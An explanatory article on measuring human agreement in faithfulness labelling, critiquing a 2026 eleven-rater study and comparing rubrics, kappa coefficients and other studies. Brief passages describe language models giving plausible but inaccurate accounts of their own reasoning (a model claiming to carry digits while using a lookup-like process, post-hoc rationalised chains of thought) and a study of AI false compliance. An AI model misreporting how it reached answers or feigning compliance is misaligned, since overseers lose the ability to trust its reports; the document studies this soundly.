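# Stabilising human faithfulness labels: expert raters, anchored rubrics and calibration over time

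## What a faithfulness label is and what agreement means

A faithfulness label records a person's judgement of whether a text written by a language model keeps to the material it was supposed to follow. Usually the rater compares a summary or answer with a source document and marks whether the document supports it. Researchers collect thousands of these labels and treat them as the standard for software that does the same checking automatically. But raters often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

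Two careful raters can label the same sentence differently because they have different background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a text about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which reports that in 1963 he became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket, and that by 1986 he had six of them. In a model's summary of the text, he has won the Masters Tournament six times. A rater who knows that the Masters champion receives a green jacket marks that sentence as supported, while a rater who does not know this marks it as unsupported. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of labelled test items) do not specify how much outside knowledge a rater may use, and Ding and colleagues blame that gap for much of the inconsistency in existing labels.

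### Two meanings of faithfulness

The golf example concerns source faithfulness, meaning whether the document or evidence that a model received supports the text it wrote. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for rating long summaries, uses a common working definition, under which a statement is an error if it contradicts the source or if the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it. The green jacket is hard to label because raters must decide what counts as "heavily imply".

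An output is faithful if its source supports it, whether or not it is true. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and then answers from them. Suppose a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support and the system answers yes. If the fetched policy pages do not mention such support, the answer is unfaithful, even if the company provides it. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reserves "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, but notes that some researchers check "facts" against the source document, which makes "factuality" mean the same as "faithfulness". A dataset's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its raters judged outputs against the source or against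 world knowledge.

Reasoning faithfulness is a different property, which is whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they together led the model to its decision. It need not list every internal computation.

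When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found features that worked like a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside features for ordinary addition. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but this plausible explanation left out part of the method. A rater could not have noticed the omission by checking a source document, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that people can judge at all whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its answer.

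According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers confuse the two kinds of faithfulness. This matters for labelling because, if raters are asked only whether a chain of reasoning is "faithful", one may check each step against the evidence while another tries to guess what happened inside the model. We would then learn little about the text from their disagreement.

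### What the labels are for

Developers test an automatic metric by computing how closely its scores follow human labels, and noisy labels make the result less certain. Krishna and colleagues had raters judge 120 summaries in two ways, with a single score for the whole summary and with a yes or no for each clause, averaged afterwards. On summaries of biomedical articles, the whole-summary scores varied more from rater to rater, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points out of 100, against 7.3 for the clause-based scores. The average uncertainty in a metric's correlation with the whole-summary scores was 0.35, against 0.15 for the clause-based ones. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so an uncertainty of 0.35 can hide the difference between a useful metric and a mediocre one. The two sets of ratings also differed in the unit judged, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disagreement.

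Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, later found that bad labels can also change how systems rank. They had four language models check 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Pairs of authors then inspected the 344 items on which at least one model had contradicted the human label with reasoning that three model judges accepted. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous items, together about 16% of the 1,749. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model built for this kind of checking, fell from second to fifth among nine systems.

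MiniCheck's score on the ambiguous items helps to explain its fall. Against the original labels, it scored 30.9 out of 100 on these items, while OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 9.4. Part of MiniCheck's earlier standing therefore came from matching the original labels on questions that had no settled answer. The 16% figure is probably an underestimate, because items on which every model agreed with the label were not re-read.

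*Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of how far automatic metrics can be trusted, assumes that the labels in LLM-AggreFact, a large collection of benchmarks, are accurate and nearly free of ambiguity, and lists this assumption as a limitation. Seo and colleagues' sample included 1,094 items from that collection, and they judged 112 of them ambiguous.

Evaluators also use human labels to validate language-model judges, which are general-purpose models instructed to rate other systems' output in place of people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several people rate each item, the evaluators merge those ratings into one "gold" label, and a judge passes if it matches the gold labels often enough. But a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one, and the merged label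 doesn't record that both seemed reasonable. In an experiment with five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Those raters were judging toxic comments, so the size of the loss may not carry over to faithfulness, though the procedure is the same.

A third use is training detectors, models that pick out unsupported passages. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one, LettuceDetect, which was trained on the RAGTruth dataset. *LUMINA* (2025) gives RAGTruth's size as 15,090 training items and 2,700 test items, in which people marked the exact words that the source did not support. They seem to have missed many unsupported passages. Yu and colleagues report that when two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the test items,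 the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, a detector lost points for correctly finding one of the newly marked passages.

There is only weak evidence that missing labels also teach a detector to overlook errors. On the re-labelled items, LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, caught only 23% of the answers that contained unsupported material. Two systems that prompt a language model and were not trained on RAGTruth caught 14% and 22%, so the training labels are not an obvious cause of LettuceDetect's low detection rate.

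### Three proposed remedies

In a study by Shin (2026), eleven raters agreed hardly better than chance. *The Reasoning Trap*, which reports the study, leaves open whether expert raters, anchored rubrics and calibration over time would help.

An expert-only cohort includes only people who know the subject or have experience with the labelling task. It addresses disagreement caused by missing knowledge. For example, both readers of the Nicklaus summary would then know what a green jacket is.

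An anchored rubric addresses differences in the criteria raters use. It is a set of written scoring criteria with an anchor for each point on the scale, meaning a description or example of what earns that score. The rubric could state in advance whether a fact that every golf follower knows counts as support.

In longitudinal calibration, raters train on shared examples until they apply the criteria in the same way. The organisers repeat the exercise throughout the project to check whether any rater has become stricter or more lenient.

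How much any of these measures could achieve depends on why raters disagree. Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous items by main cause. In 37.7% the document gave incomplete or indirect information, in 29.6% the wording allowed more than one reading, and in 10.1% the verdict depended on rounding or numerical precision. Missing knowledge accounted for 20.1%; one such item required knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. If those shares are typical, subject experts would directly resolve about a fifth of the disputes. The annotator instructions in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) similarly list an unclear source and an unclear statement as obstacles, alongside a rater who is not capable of the task.

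### Agreement and validity

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters give the same item the same label, and intra-rater agreement is how consistently one rater labels the same item on two occasions. Either can be high while the other is low. The readers of the Nicklaus summary disagree with each other, yet each may give the same answer month after month. A team can also grow stricter together, so that its members agree with each other at every stage but not with their own earlier labels.

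Validity is whether a label correctly measures what it is meant to measure, however well the raters agree. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives a good reason to keep validity separate from agreement. Most benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who give one verdict per summary accept summaries that are mostly right. They had five language models label each sentence separately, then compared the human verdicts with the average of the sentence labels and with the minimum, which is zero if any sentence is unsupported. The average followed the human verdicts more closely than the minimum did for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm.

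The clearest evidence comes from AggreFact-Other, where all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A human annotator checked 28 such sentences and found 22 unsupported. Raters could agree perfectly about summaries like these and still be wrong by the benchmark's own definition, and a metric that was lenient in the same way would rank higher. HaluEval is weaker evidence about human raters than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues treat its labels as human but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator.

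### Kappa and related coefficients

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that receive matching labels. Seo and colleagues report 52.4% for the first pass over their 344 difficult items. A bare percentage like that is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would have matched by luck. Kappa, a family of coefficients, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

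Suppose two raters label 100 items and their answers fall out as follows.

| | Rater B: faithful | Rater B: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: faithful | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Rater A: unfaithful | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters match on 94 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.94. Each rater called half the items faithful. Two people labelling at random at those rates would both choose "faithful" on a quarter of the items (0.5 × 0.5) and both choose "unfaithful" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88, which means the raters achieved 88% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict. If the labels were split less evenly, the same 94% agreement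 would give a lower kappa.

Several versions are in use, along with two coefficients from outside the family:

- Cohen's kappa compares two raters, or one rater on two occasions, and works out chance agreement from how often each used each label.
- Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two ratings per item and works out chance agreement from the label frequencies of all raters pooled together.
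- Weighted kappa suits ordered scales, because it treats a gap between 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and copes with any number of raters, missing ratings and different types of scale.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical scores and gives the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items.

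Researchers often translate kappa values into words with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary, and they do not show whether labels are good enough for a given purpose. The two raters above would count as "almost perfect" even though they disagree on six items in every hundred. In Seo and colleagues' corrected ranking, 1.7 points separate third place from sixth, so that much disagreement could be enough to reorder the systems in between.

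## A 2026 study that found near-chance agreement

Shin's May 2026 preprint, *The Reasoning Trap*, is mainly about multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a language model exchange answers over several rounds before settling on one. Shin argues that debate tends to keep the answers accurate while the reasoning behind them becomes less well supported by the evidence. To measure this, Shin built an automatic metric that splits reasoning into separate claims and scores how well the supplied evidence supports each one. Shin used the human study to check the metric, and predicted before the study that its scores would correlate with human ratings at above 0.70.

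Shin calls the property "reasoning faithfulness", but the metric compares claims with supplied evidence, so it measures source faithfulness in reasoning instead of in a summary or an answer.

Ten people rated 30 items in Korean from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Three rated 200 items in English from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts of biomedical papers. Two people did both, so there were eleven raters in total. For each item, a rater read a model's multi-step reasoning alongside the evidence and broke the reasoning down into claims. The rater then scored the reasoning's faithfulness on a five-point scale and recorded, yes or no, whether it contained an unsupported claim.

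Shin says little about who the raters were. One figure caption calls a shared rater an "expert", but the main text lists a lack of specialised expert training among the practices the study examined.

### The ratings

Fleiss's kappa for the five-point score was at most +0.018 in either group. In the English group, observed agreement was 0.222 and chance agreement was 0.217, which gives:

kappa = (0.222 − 0.217) / (1 − 0.217) ≈ 0.006

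The three English raters all gave the same score to only nine of the 200 items (4.5%). Three people picking at random among five options would all match on about 4%. On a quarter of the items, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart.

The Korean raters differed even in overall severity, with mean scores ranging from 1.97 to 4.68 on the five-point scale. One rater flagged an unsupported claim in 100% of the same 30 items where another flagged one in 5%, a gap too wide to be explained by the choice of agreement coefficient.

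However, some of the published figures do not fit the design. The rater who flagged 5% would have had to flag one and a half of the 30 items. The same rater's mean score of 4.68 would require the 30 scores to total 140.4, which is impossible with whole-number scores. Skipped items or repeated ratings could explain both figures, but the preprint mentions neither.

A more serious problem is that Shin reports kappas near zero between the eight people who rated only Korean items and the one person who rated only English items. Kappa compares two people's labels for the same items, but under the stated design that one person shared no items with the other eight, so these values are not evidence of disagreement.

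### What Shin claims about the remedies

Shin concludes that faithfulness ratings do not provide a stable standard when they are collected in the usual way, with five-point or yes/no questions, agreement checks within a single subject area, no specialised training for raters and no repeat ratings in a different setting. Shin also concludes that any metric tuned only to such ratings inherits their instability. Shin explicitly rejects the stronger conclusion that human judgement is worthless, but did not compute the planned correlation between the metric and the human scores because Shin judged those scores too unstable for the comparison.

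Shin then names four measures that might raise agreement: more elaborate training, expert-only cohorts, structured rubrics with explicit anchoring criteria, and longitudinal calibration. Whether any of them would work "remains an open empirical question we do not pre-judge", and Shin does not rank them by how promising they are.

This caution is appropriate, because the study could not have tested any of the four. Shin describes a single rubric for both groups, and the study had no expert group, alternative rubric or programme of repeated training for comparison. The raters' disagreement therefore does not show that experts or anchors would have prevented it. The low kappa could also come from the wording of the question, the difficulty of the texts or the way the coefficient treats a five-point scale.

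### The two people who rated in both groups

Shin treats the two shared raters' results as a cross-context form of test-retest, a check of whether people agree with themselves. The raters' mean scores differed between the groups by 0.80 and 1.40 points, and the shares of items they flagged differed by 28.0 and 47.5 percentage points.

These two people judged claims about Wikipedia facts in one group and claims about biomedical research in the other, so the differences mix the effects of language, subject and the particular texts. A true retest would have repeated the same items, so the study does not measure intra-rater agreement in the usual sense. Shin writes at one point that the two groups diverge "on the same items", which contradicts the design described elsewhere in the preprint.

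The appendix does not say which English mean belongs to which rater, but the shifts between languages make it possible to work this out. Rater H's mean was 1.97 in Korean and 0.80 higher in English, which gives 2.77. Rater L's mean was 4.68 in Korean and 1.40 lower in English, which gives 3.28. Both results appear among the three English means, and the flag rates match up in the same way. The remaining figures belong to Rater K, who rated only in English.

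| | Korean items (FEVER) | English items (SciFact) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater H, mean score | 1.97 | 2.77 |
| Rater L, mean score | 4.68 | 3.28 |
| Rater K, mean score | did not rate | 2.61 |
| Rater H, items flagged | 100% | 72.0% |
| Rater L, items flagged | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Rater K, items flagged | did not rate | 48.1% |

The two shared raters were the harshest and the most lenient of the ten people in the Korean group, but their ratings were closer in English. The gap between their mean scores fell from 2.71 points in Korean to 0.51 in English, and the gap between their flag rates fell from 95 percentage points to 19.5.

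The opposite directions give Shin some support. If the English texts had just been more faithful than the Korean ones, both raters should have scored the English texts higher, but Rater L scored them lower. The raters must have applied the scale differently between the groups.

But several things besides an unstable rater could explain the difference. Raters may well know some of the facts in a Wikipedia-based item, and one who counts that knowledge as support will score the item very differently from one who doesn't. Few people have outside knowledge of a biomedical finding, so the same two raters would have less to disagree about. Practice on the first batch may also have helped with the second, though Shin does not report which batch came first. Finally, these two raters came from the ends of the Korean group, and people with extreme results on one measurement tend to look less extreme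 on the next, regardless of what changes in between.

For the same reason, the pair is a poor guide to how far the other raters' scores would have shifted. If every pair of the ten raters had been equally likely to volunteer for both groups, the chance of getting exactly the two extremes would have been 1 in 45. The shifts are larger than the 0.67-point range of mean scores in the English group but well below the 2.71-point range in the Korean group, so Shin's statement that they exceed the variation between raters holds only for the English group.

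### The five-point score and the yes/no flag

The near-zero kappa is partly due to the choice of coefficient. Fleiss's kappa in its usual, unweighted form treats a 4 and a 5 as total disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. If one rater scores four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they rank the texts identically, but their unweighted Cohen's kappa is −0.23. Shin's methods section lists a weighted kappa, but the results include none for the human raters.

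There are signs that a weighted figure would be higher. If three raters each picked at random from five equally likely scores, their highest and lowest scores would be at least three points apart on 48% of items. The English raters were that far apart on only 25%. A preference for the middle of the scale would also narrow the gap, but it can only have been mild, because chance agreement was 0.217 and five equally popular scores would give 0.20. With a preference that mild, random picking would still produce a gap that wide on about a third of items. The English raters were therefore probably closer to one another than the kappa of 0.006 suggests, but confirming this would require a calculation from the raw ratings.

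The yes/no flag gives stronger evidence that the raters were not guessing and had some shared idea of what support means. When the three English raters scored 200 items on the five-point scale, their pairwise kappas ranged from −0.012 to +0.028. When they judged whether the same items contained an unsupported claim, the kappas ranged from 0.146 to 0.583. The highest counts as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

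*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) reports a similar split. Three trained graduate students judged 359 claims that a language model had made about patients' interviews. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.424 on whether the patient's words supported the claim and 0.575 on whether the model's inference was correct. When the same students judged whether the model had over- or underestimated the severity of symptoms, alpha was 0.038. The raters and their training were the same for all three questions, so the drop in agreement must have come from what the last question asked.

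In Shin's study, too, the content of the question changed along with its format. A rater needs to find only one unsupported claim to flag an item, but scoring it from 1 to 5 also requires deciding how many such claims there are, how much each matters, and whether a mistake in the final step outweighs three sound steps before it. The mean scores suggest that raters made these decisions differently. Rater K gave the lowest average score of the three English raters but also flagged the fewest items, while Rater H flagged the most. We can't tell from this design whether fewer options or a simpler question produced the better agreement.

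Agreement in the Korean group was also poor on the yes/no question. Kappas for pairs of raters clustered near zero, and among the eight people who rated only in Korean, 8 of the 28 pairs had negative kappas. Some of this is an artefact. A rater who gives every item the same label has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone who uses both labels, so Rater H, who flagged everything, lowers the kappa of every pair that includes them. The sample of 30 items is also very small. If two raters' true agreement were at chance level and their labels evenly split, the standard error of kappa would be about 0.18, so some negative values are to be expected. Even allowing for both effects, the Korean group shows no sign of substantial agreement, so a simpler question was evidently not enough on its own.

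Shin offers a different explanation for the 0.583 agreement between Raters L and K, the best pair, suggesting that familiarity with the subject drove it. Shin did not measure familiarity, and Rater H, who judged the same 200 English items, agreed much less with at least one of the pair. The explanation may be right, but it is only a guess about the value of expertise.

### Comparisons with automatic methods

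Shin found the human ratings unstable and argues that the automatic metric is more stable. The main evidence is that the metric still ranked the reasoning methods in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.0) when a different language model split the reasoning into claims.

That check used only three methods, with 50 texts from each. Three methods can be ordered in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. A broader check of eight methods is more convincing. It varied how the metric compares sentences and gave correlations of 0.94 to 1.00.

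Neither check is comparable with the human result, though. The metric's rankings use averages over many texts, which smooth out disagreements about single items, while the human raters' kappas measure agreement on single items. At that level the two models did not agree closely either, since the sets of claims they extracted from the same text had an average overlap score of 0.49, where 1 is a complete match. A fair comparison would test whether the human raters' average scores also rank the reasoning methods consistently, but Shin does not report this. Stability also doesn't show that the metric is correct, since a program that applies the same procedure every time can be consistently wrong.

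Shin also ran an exploratory test on 15 items from the human study. The human raters identified none of the 15 as unfaithful. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified six on average, and the best of them, Llama-3-70B, identified nine. Shin calls this a sixfold improvement, though a ratio to zero is undefined, and suggests that models could complement human raters.

Nobody had independently established that the 15 items were unfaithful. Shin selected them because a theorem in the preprint predicts that they would be. According to the theorem, if the models in a debate see only the previous round's output and never go back to the evidence, the information that their output carries about the evidence cannot increase, on average, from round to round. Because the theorem is about averages, it does not determine whether a particular text contains an unsupported claim.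 If most of the 15 texts were well supported, the human raters were right and the models raised false alarms.

The probe also had no faithful items, so a program that called everything unfaithful would have scored 15 out of 15.

It is also unclear how the human score came to be zero. Rater H flagged every Korean item, so if the 15 came from that set, the zero must refer to some combined verdict or to the five-point score. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), another preprint by Shin from the same month, also reports a score of 0 out of 15. In that study, ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and tried to tell real compliance with instructions from false compliance. Their majority vote correctly identified none of the 15 compliant responses, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.130. It is not known whether the two zeros are connected.

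### Higher agreement in other studies from 2026

Shin's conclusion is about prevailing practice in general, but several other teams obtained much better agreement in the same year with fairly ordinary methods.

In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators who were not authors judged 100 individual claims. They agreed on 94 when choosing between supported and not supported (kappa 0.81) and on 91 when choosing among four verdicts (kappa 0.74). *ragR* (2026), which presents software for evaluating RAG systems, had two annotators judge faithfulness in three experiments of 77 to 175 items each. They agreed on 95% to 96% of items, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.75.

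Both of those used categories, so they fit the idea that a graded score was the problem in Shin's study. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does not fit it. Its two annotators scored 50 answers anywhere from 0 to 1, which leaves far more room for disagreement than a five-point scale. Their scores correlated at 0.96 and were within 0.2 of each other for 96% of the answers. When the researchers reduced the scores to two categories, kappa was 0.93.

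These annotators were told that a score of 1 meant the context supported every claim in the answer, and 0 meant it supported none. This strongly implies that a score in between is the proportion of supported claims, which two people can work out by counting. A faithfulness score of "3 out of 5" has no such meaning unless somebody defines it. The comparison suggests that anchored rubrics may improve agreement, but it cannot show that the definitions caused the agreement here, because no second pair of annotators worked without them.

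None of these teams re-rated Shin's items, and their task was probably easier. Each had two annotators judge single claims or answers from retrieval systems, whereas Shin's raters had to break down multi-step reasoning, much of it from debates between models. Two raters who split such a text into different claims may disagree about its faithfulness before either has looked at the evidence.

Near-chance agreement may also be more common than the literature suggests, because researchers can drop a question that produces poor agreement. That team piloted the question about symptom severity, which had an alpha of 0.038, and left it out of the final analysis. Shin deserves credit for reporting a bad result prominently. Still, these higher figures show that people can agree on whether a text keeps to its source.

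### The missing rubric

The rubric the raters used would be the most useful document for interpreting Shin's result. According to the preprint, an appendix reproduces it, but that appendix contains only statistics on each rater. Shin's description of the accompanying archive on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research materials, lists raw outputs, costs, anonymised ratings and analysis scripts, but no rubric.

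According to the preprint, Shin calibrated the rubric against Landis and Koch's table. This is puzzling, because that table only describes how well raters agreed after scoring. It doesn't help a rater decide whether a text deserves a 2 or a 4.

Without the rubric, we don't know whether the five points had anchors. If they did, the result would be evidence against anchored rubrics, at least for this kind of text. But Shin lists "explicit anchoring criteria" among the untested remedies, which suggests that they did not. We also don't know whether raters could count outside knowledge as support, or whether they took "faithfulness" to mean that the evidence backed each claim, that the argument was sound, or that the text showed how the model had really reached its answer. Shin has announced a later version of the preprint, but the planned addition is another experiment on language models, which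 would not answer these questions.

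## Deciding what raters are asked to judge

The rubric from the eleven-rater study is missing, so outsiders can't tell what question its raters thought they were answering. Before recruiting or training raters, a project has to settle what question they will answer. If the question is vague, raters will disagree no matter how much expertise or practice they have.

Ding and colleagues give an example from a news report about a factory planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. The plan provoked a backlash in 2007 over pollution, and the local government moved the factory to a more remote site. According to a model's summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The report supports this sentence if "in 2007" is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. An expert on Chinese industry or a rater with weeks of training could read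 it either way. Their labels will match reliably only if the instructions explain how to label a sentence with two readings.

Whoever writes the instructions has to decide how much text each label covers, which property it describes, and whether raters may give an answer between yes and no.

### How much text each label covers

Most researchers ask for one verdict on the whole text. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found 44 in which people rated the summaries. In 37 of these, raters judged the whole summary, and in six they judged smaller units such as sentences. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the raters agreed.

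Their own comparison of whole-summary scores with averaged clause labels, described earlier, used three raters for each judgement. They made the clauses by splitting sentences at conjunctions and punctuation. The table shows the average standard deviation of raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Averaged clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY (science fiction stories) | 18.5 | 6.8 |
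| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The columns differed in more than the unit. The whole-summary scores for SQuALITY came from an earlier study, whose raters used a scale from 1 to 100 and had helped to create the dataset. Krishna and colleagues hired other freelancers to rate the clauses. They collected both sets of PubMed ratings themselves, from people used to reading research papers, and the improvement on PubMed was smaller. But the PubMed raters scored whole summaries on a five-point scale and clauses with a yes or no, so some of the gain may come from the simpler scale.

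A narrow spread also doesn't prove that raters agree about individual clauses, because averaging hides their differences. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and each rater has an 80% chance of marking any clause as supported, regardless of its content. The standard deviation of their scores would be about 9 points, close to the clause-based figures in the table, although their agreement on single clauses would be no better than chance. Krishna and colleagues' raters were probably not guessing, since their clause scores ranked the systems in the same order as the whole-summary scores did on both datasets. But checking whether raters find the same errors requires measuring agreement clause by clause.

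The rule for combining clause labels into a verdict on the summary also matters. Krishna and colleagues average the labels, so a summary with one unsupported clause out of 20 scores 95 out of 100. Most benchmarks use a stricter rule, under which that one clause makes the whole summary unfaithful. The strict rule also magnifies small mistakes. If a rater wrongly flags 3% of supported clauses, a fully supported summary of 20 clauses has a 54% chance of passing (0.97 to the power of 20). Two such raters, making their mistakes independently, would give that summary the same verdict only about half the time. The clause labels are therefore worth keeping, because they show that the raters differ over one clause and agree on the rest.

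Asking for a single verdict does not avoid this problem, because people seem not to apply the strict rule when they judge a whole summary. Zhang and colleagues found that human verdicts often correlated more closely with the average of sentence labels than with the minimum. However, the sentence labels came from language models, and one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the average for a long summary. Model errors could therefore make people appear to average the labels even if they were applying the strict rule.

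To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues worked out how often a model could be wrong before the comparison became unreliable. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences. On AggreFact-Other, the least accurate model disagreed with the annotator on 28.6% of sentences, narrowly below the limit of 32.2%. The other models had wider margins.

The size of the problem varies widely between benchmarks. The five models unanimously flagged 40% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other, but only 7% in DiverSumm and 2% in AggreFact-CNN. The annotator upheld 22 of 28 flags in AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 in DiverSumm and 10 of 13 in AggreFact-CNN. If the share upheld in AggreFact-Other holds generally, nearly a third of that benchmark's "faithful" summaries contain an unsupported sentence.

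Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters fall back on an overall impression because checking every sentence is demanding. The benchmarks do not fit this explanation well. DiverSumm had fewer suspect labels than AggreFact-Other, even though its summaries average more than eight sentences and AggreFact-Other's about two. However, both benchmarks pool datasets whose original raters worked under different instructions, which may matter more than length. It is also unclear whether raters noticed the unfaithful sentences and forgave them or missed them. A rater who misses half of all errors will flag a summary with four errors more often than a summary with one, so the verdicts would look as if the rater had averaged across sentences.

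Asking about each sentence helps in either case, but a sentence may still be too large a unit. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison within sentences, using human labels for the sentences and model labels for the claims in them, and the average again beat the minimum in every test. Smaller units take more work to label, however. Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of using fewer labels by keeping a random half of the clause labels they had already collected for each summary. The summaries ranked in nearly the same order as with the full set (a rank correlation of 0.89), although scores varied more between raters.

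### Which property the label describes

Raters can check source faithfulness against the source, but for reasoning faithfulness they have only the model's explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this makes reasoning faithfulness impossible for people to judge, because anyone who understood the model's process well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Raters can judge only whether the explanation sounds right, which is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating reasoning faithfulness.

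They extend the argument to indirect tests, such as whether an explanation helps people use a model well. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each prediction, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked.

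If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, high agreement on reasoning faithfulness may only show that raters share a sense of what good reasoning looks like. In the addition example, two careful raters who read that the model added 36 and 59 by carrying the one would probably both accept the explanation. They would agree perfectly while missing the lookup-like process that the researchers found inside the model.

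That example also shows a limit to the argument, because people can sometimes check an explanation if they have evidence from inside the model. The researchers did not understand the whole model, but they could trace enough of one calculation to compare it with the explanation. Raters who see only text do not have that evidence.

One reply is to ask raters about something narrower that they can observe. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) had people check whether a model's final answer matched its stated reasoning. The models were answering questions about images, and for some items the researchers had planted a false opening in the reasoning, such as a wrong count of the chairs in a picture. If a model's reasoning concludes that there are five chairs but its answer is "three", a rater can see the inconsistency without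 knowing anything about the model's internals.

Eight people took part, and three of them judged each of 600 examples. All three agreed on 554 examples (92.3%), and Fleiss's kappa was 0.879. The raters' majority verdict agreed with a language-model judge 91.8% of the time. The raters' kappa fell to 0.819 for items in which a planted falsehood was followed by "but I think", probably because the reasoning then changed direction and its conclusion was harder to identify. Zhao and colleagues say that their measure is not a full test of whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. A model could settle on an answer first and then write a consistent justification for it.

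Raters can also check reasoning against a supplied text, one step at a time. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a step as faithful if the text directly supports it or if it follows logically from the text. This is source faithfulness applied to reasoning, and it is close to what the eleven-rater study was meant to measure. Four annotators, who had bachelor's degrees and some knowledge of language-model reasoning, trained on a list of error types. They then worked in two pairs to label 437 pieces of reasoning. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the type of error.

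Pham and colleagues chose items that were hard in one respect: three language-model judges had disagreed on them. But the researchers had also removed questions that did not fit their definition. For example, some exam questions ask which new fact would weaken an argument, and a passage cannot support a fact it does not contain. An automatic filter for such questions dropped 65% of one exam dataset and 52% of another. Annotators could also reject unsuitable reasoning before labelling it. They may therefore have agreed well partly because they labelled only items that had a clear answer.

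*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the harder question of whether reasoning reflects the model's internal process. The researchers accept that nobody can observe that process, so they use visible warning signs instead. Their guidelines describe two kinds of unfaithful reasoning: steps written afterwards to justify an answer already chosen, and steps with no real causal connection to the question or answer. They later divided these into eight more specific signs. The most common were skipped steps, at 24% of cases, and selective explanation, at 20%.

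Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 examples in three rounds. They first worked independently, recording a verdict, their confidence and, for unfaithful reasoning, the cause and the steps responsible. They then discussed disagreements and low-confidence cases. In the last round, they checked each other's labels and discarded any example on which they still disagreed. Cohen's kappa, calculated after the discussions and discards, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across four subject areas. The experts could therefore reach a shared verdict on most examples, but these figures don't measure how often they would have agreed working separately.

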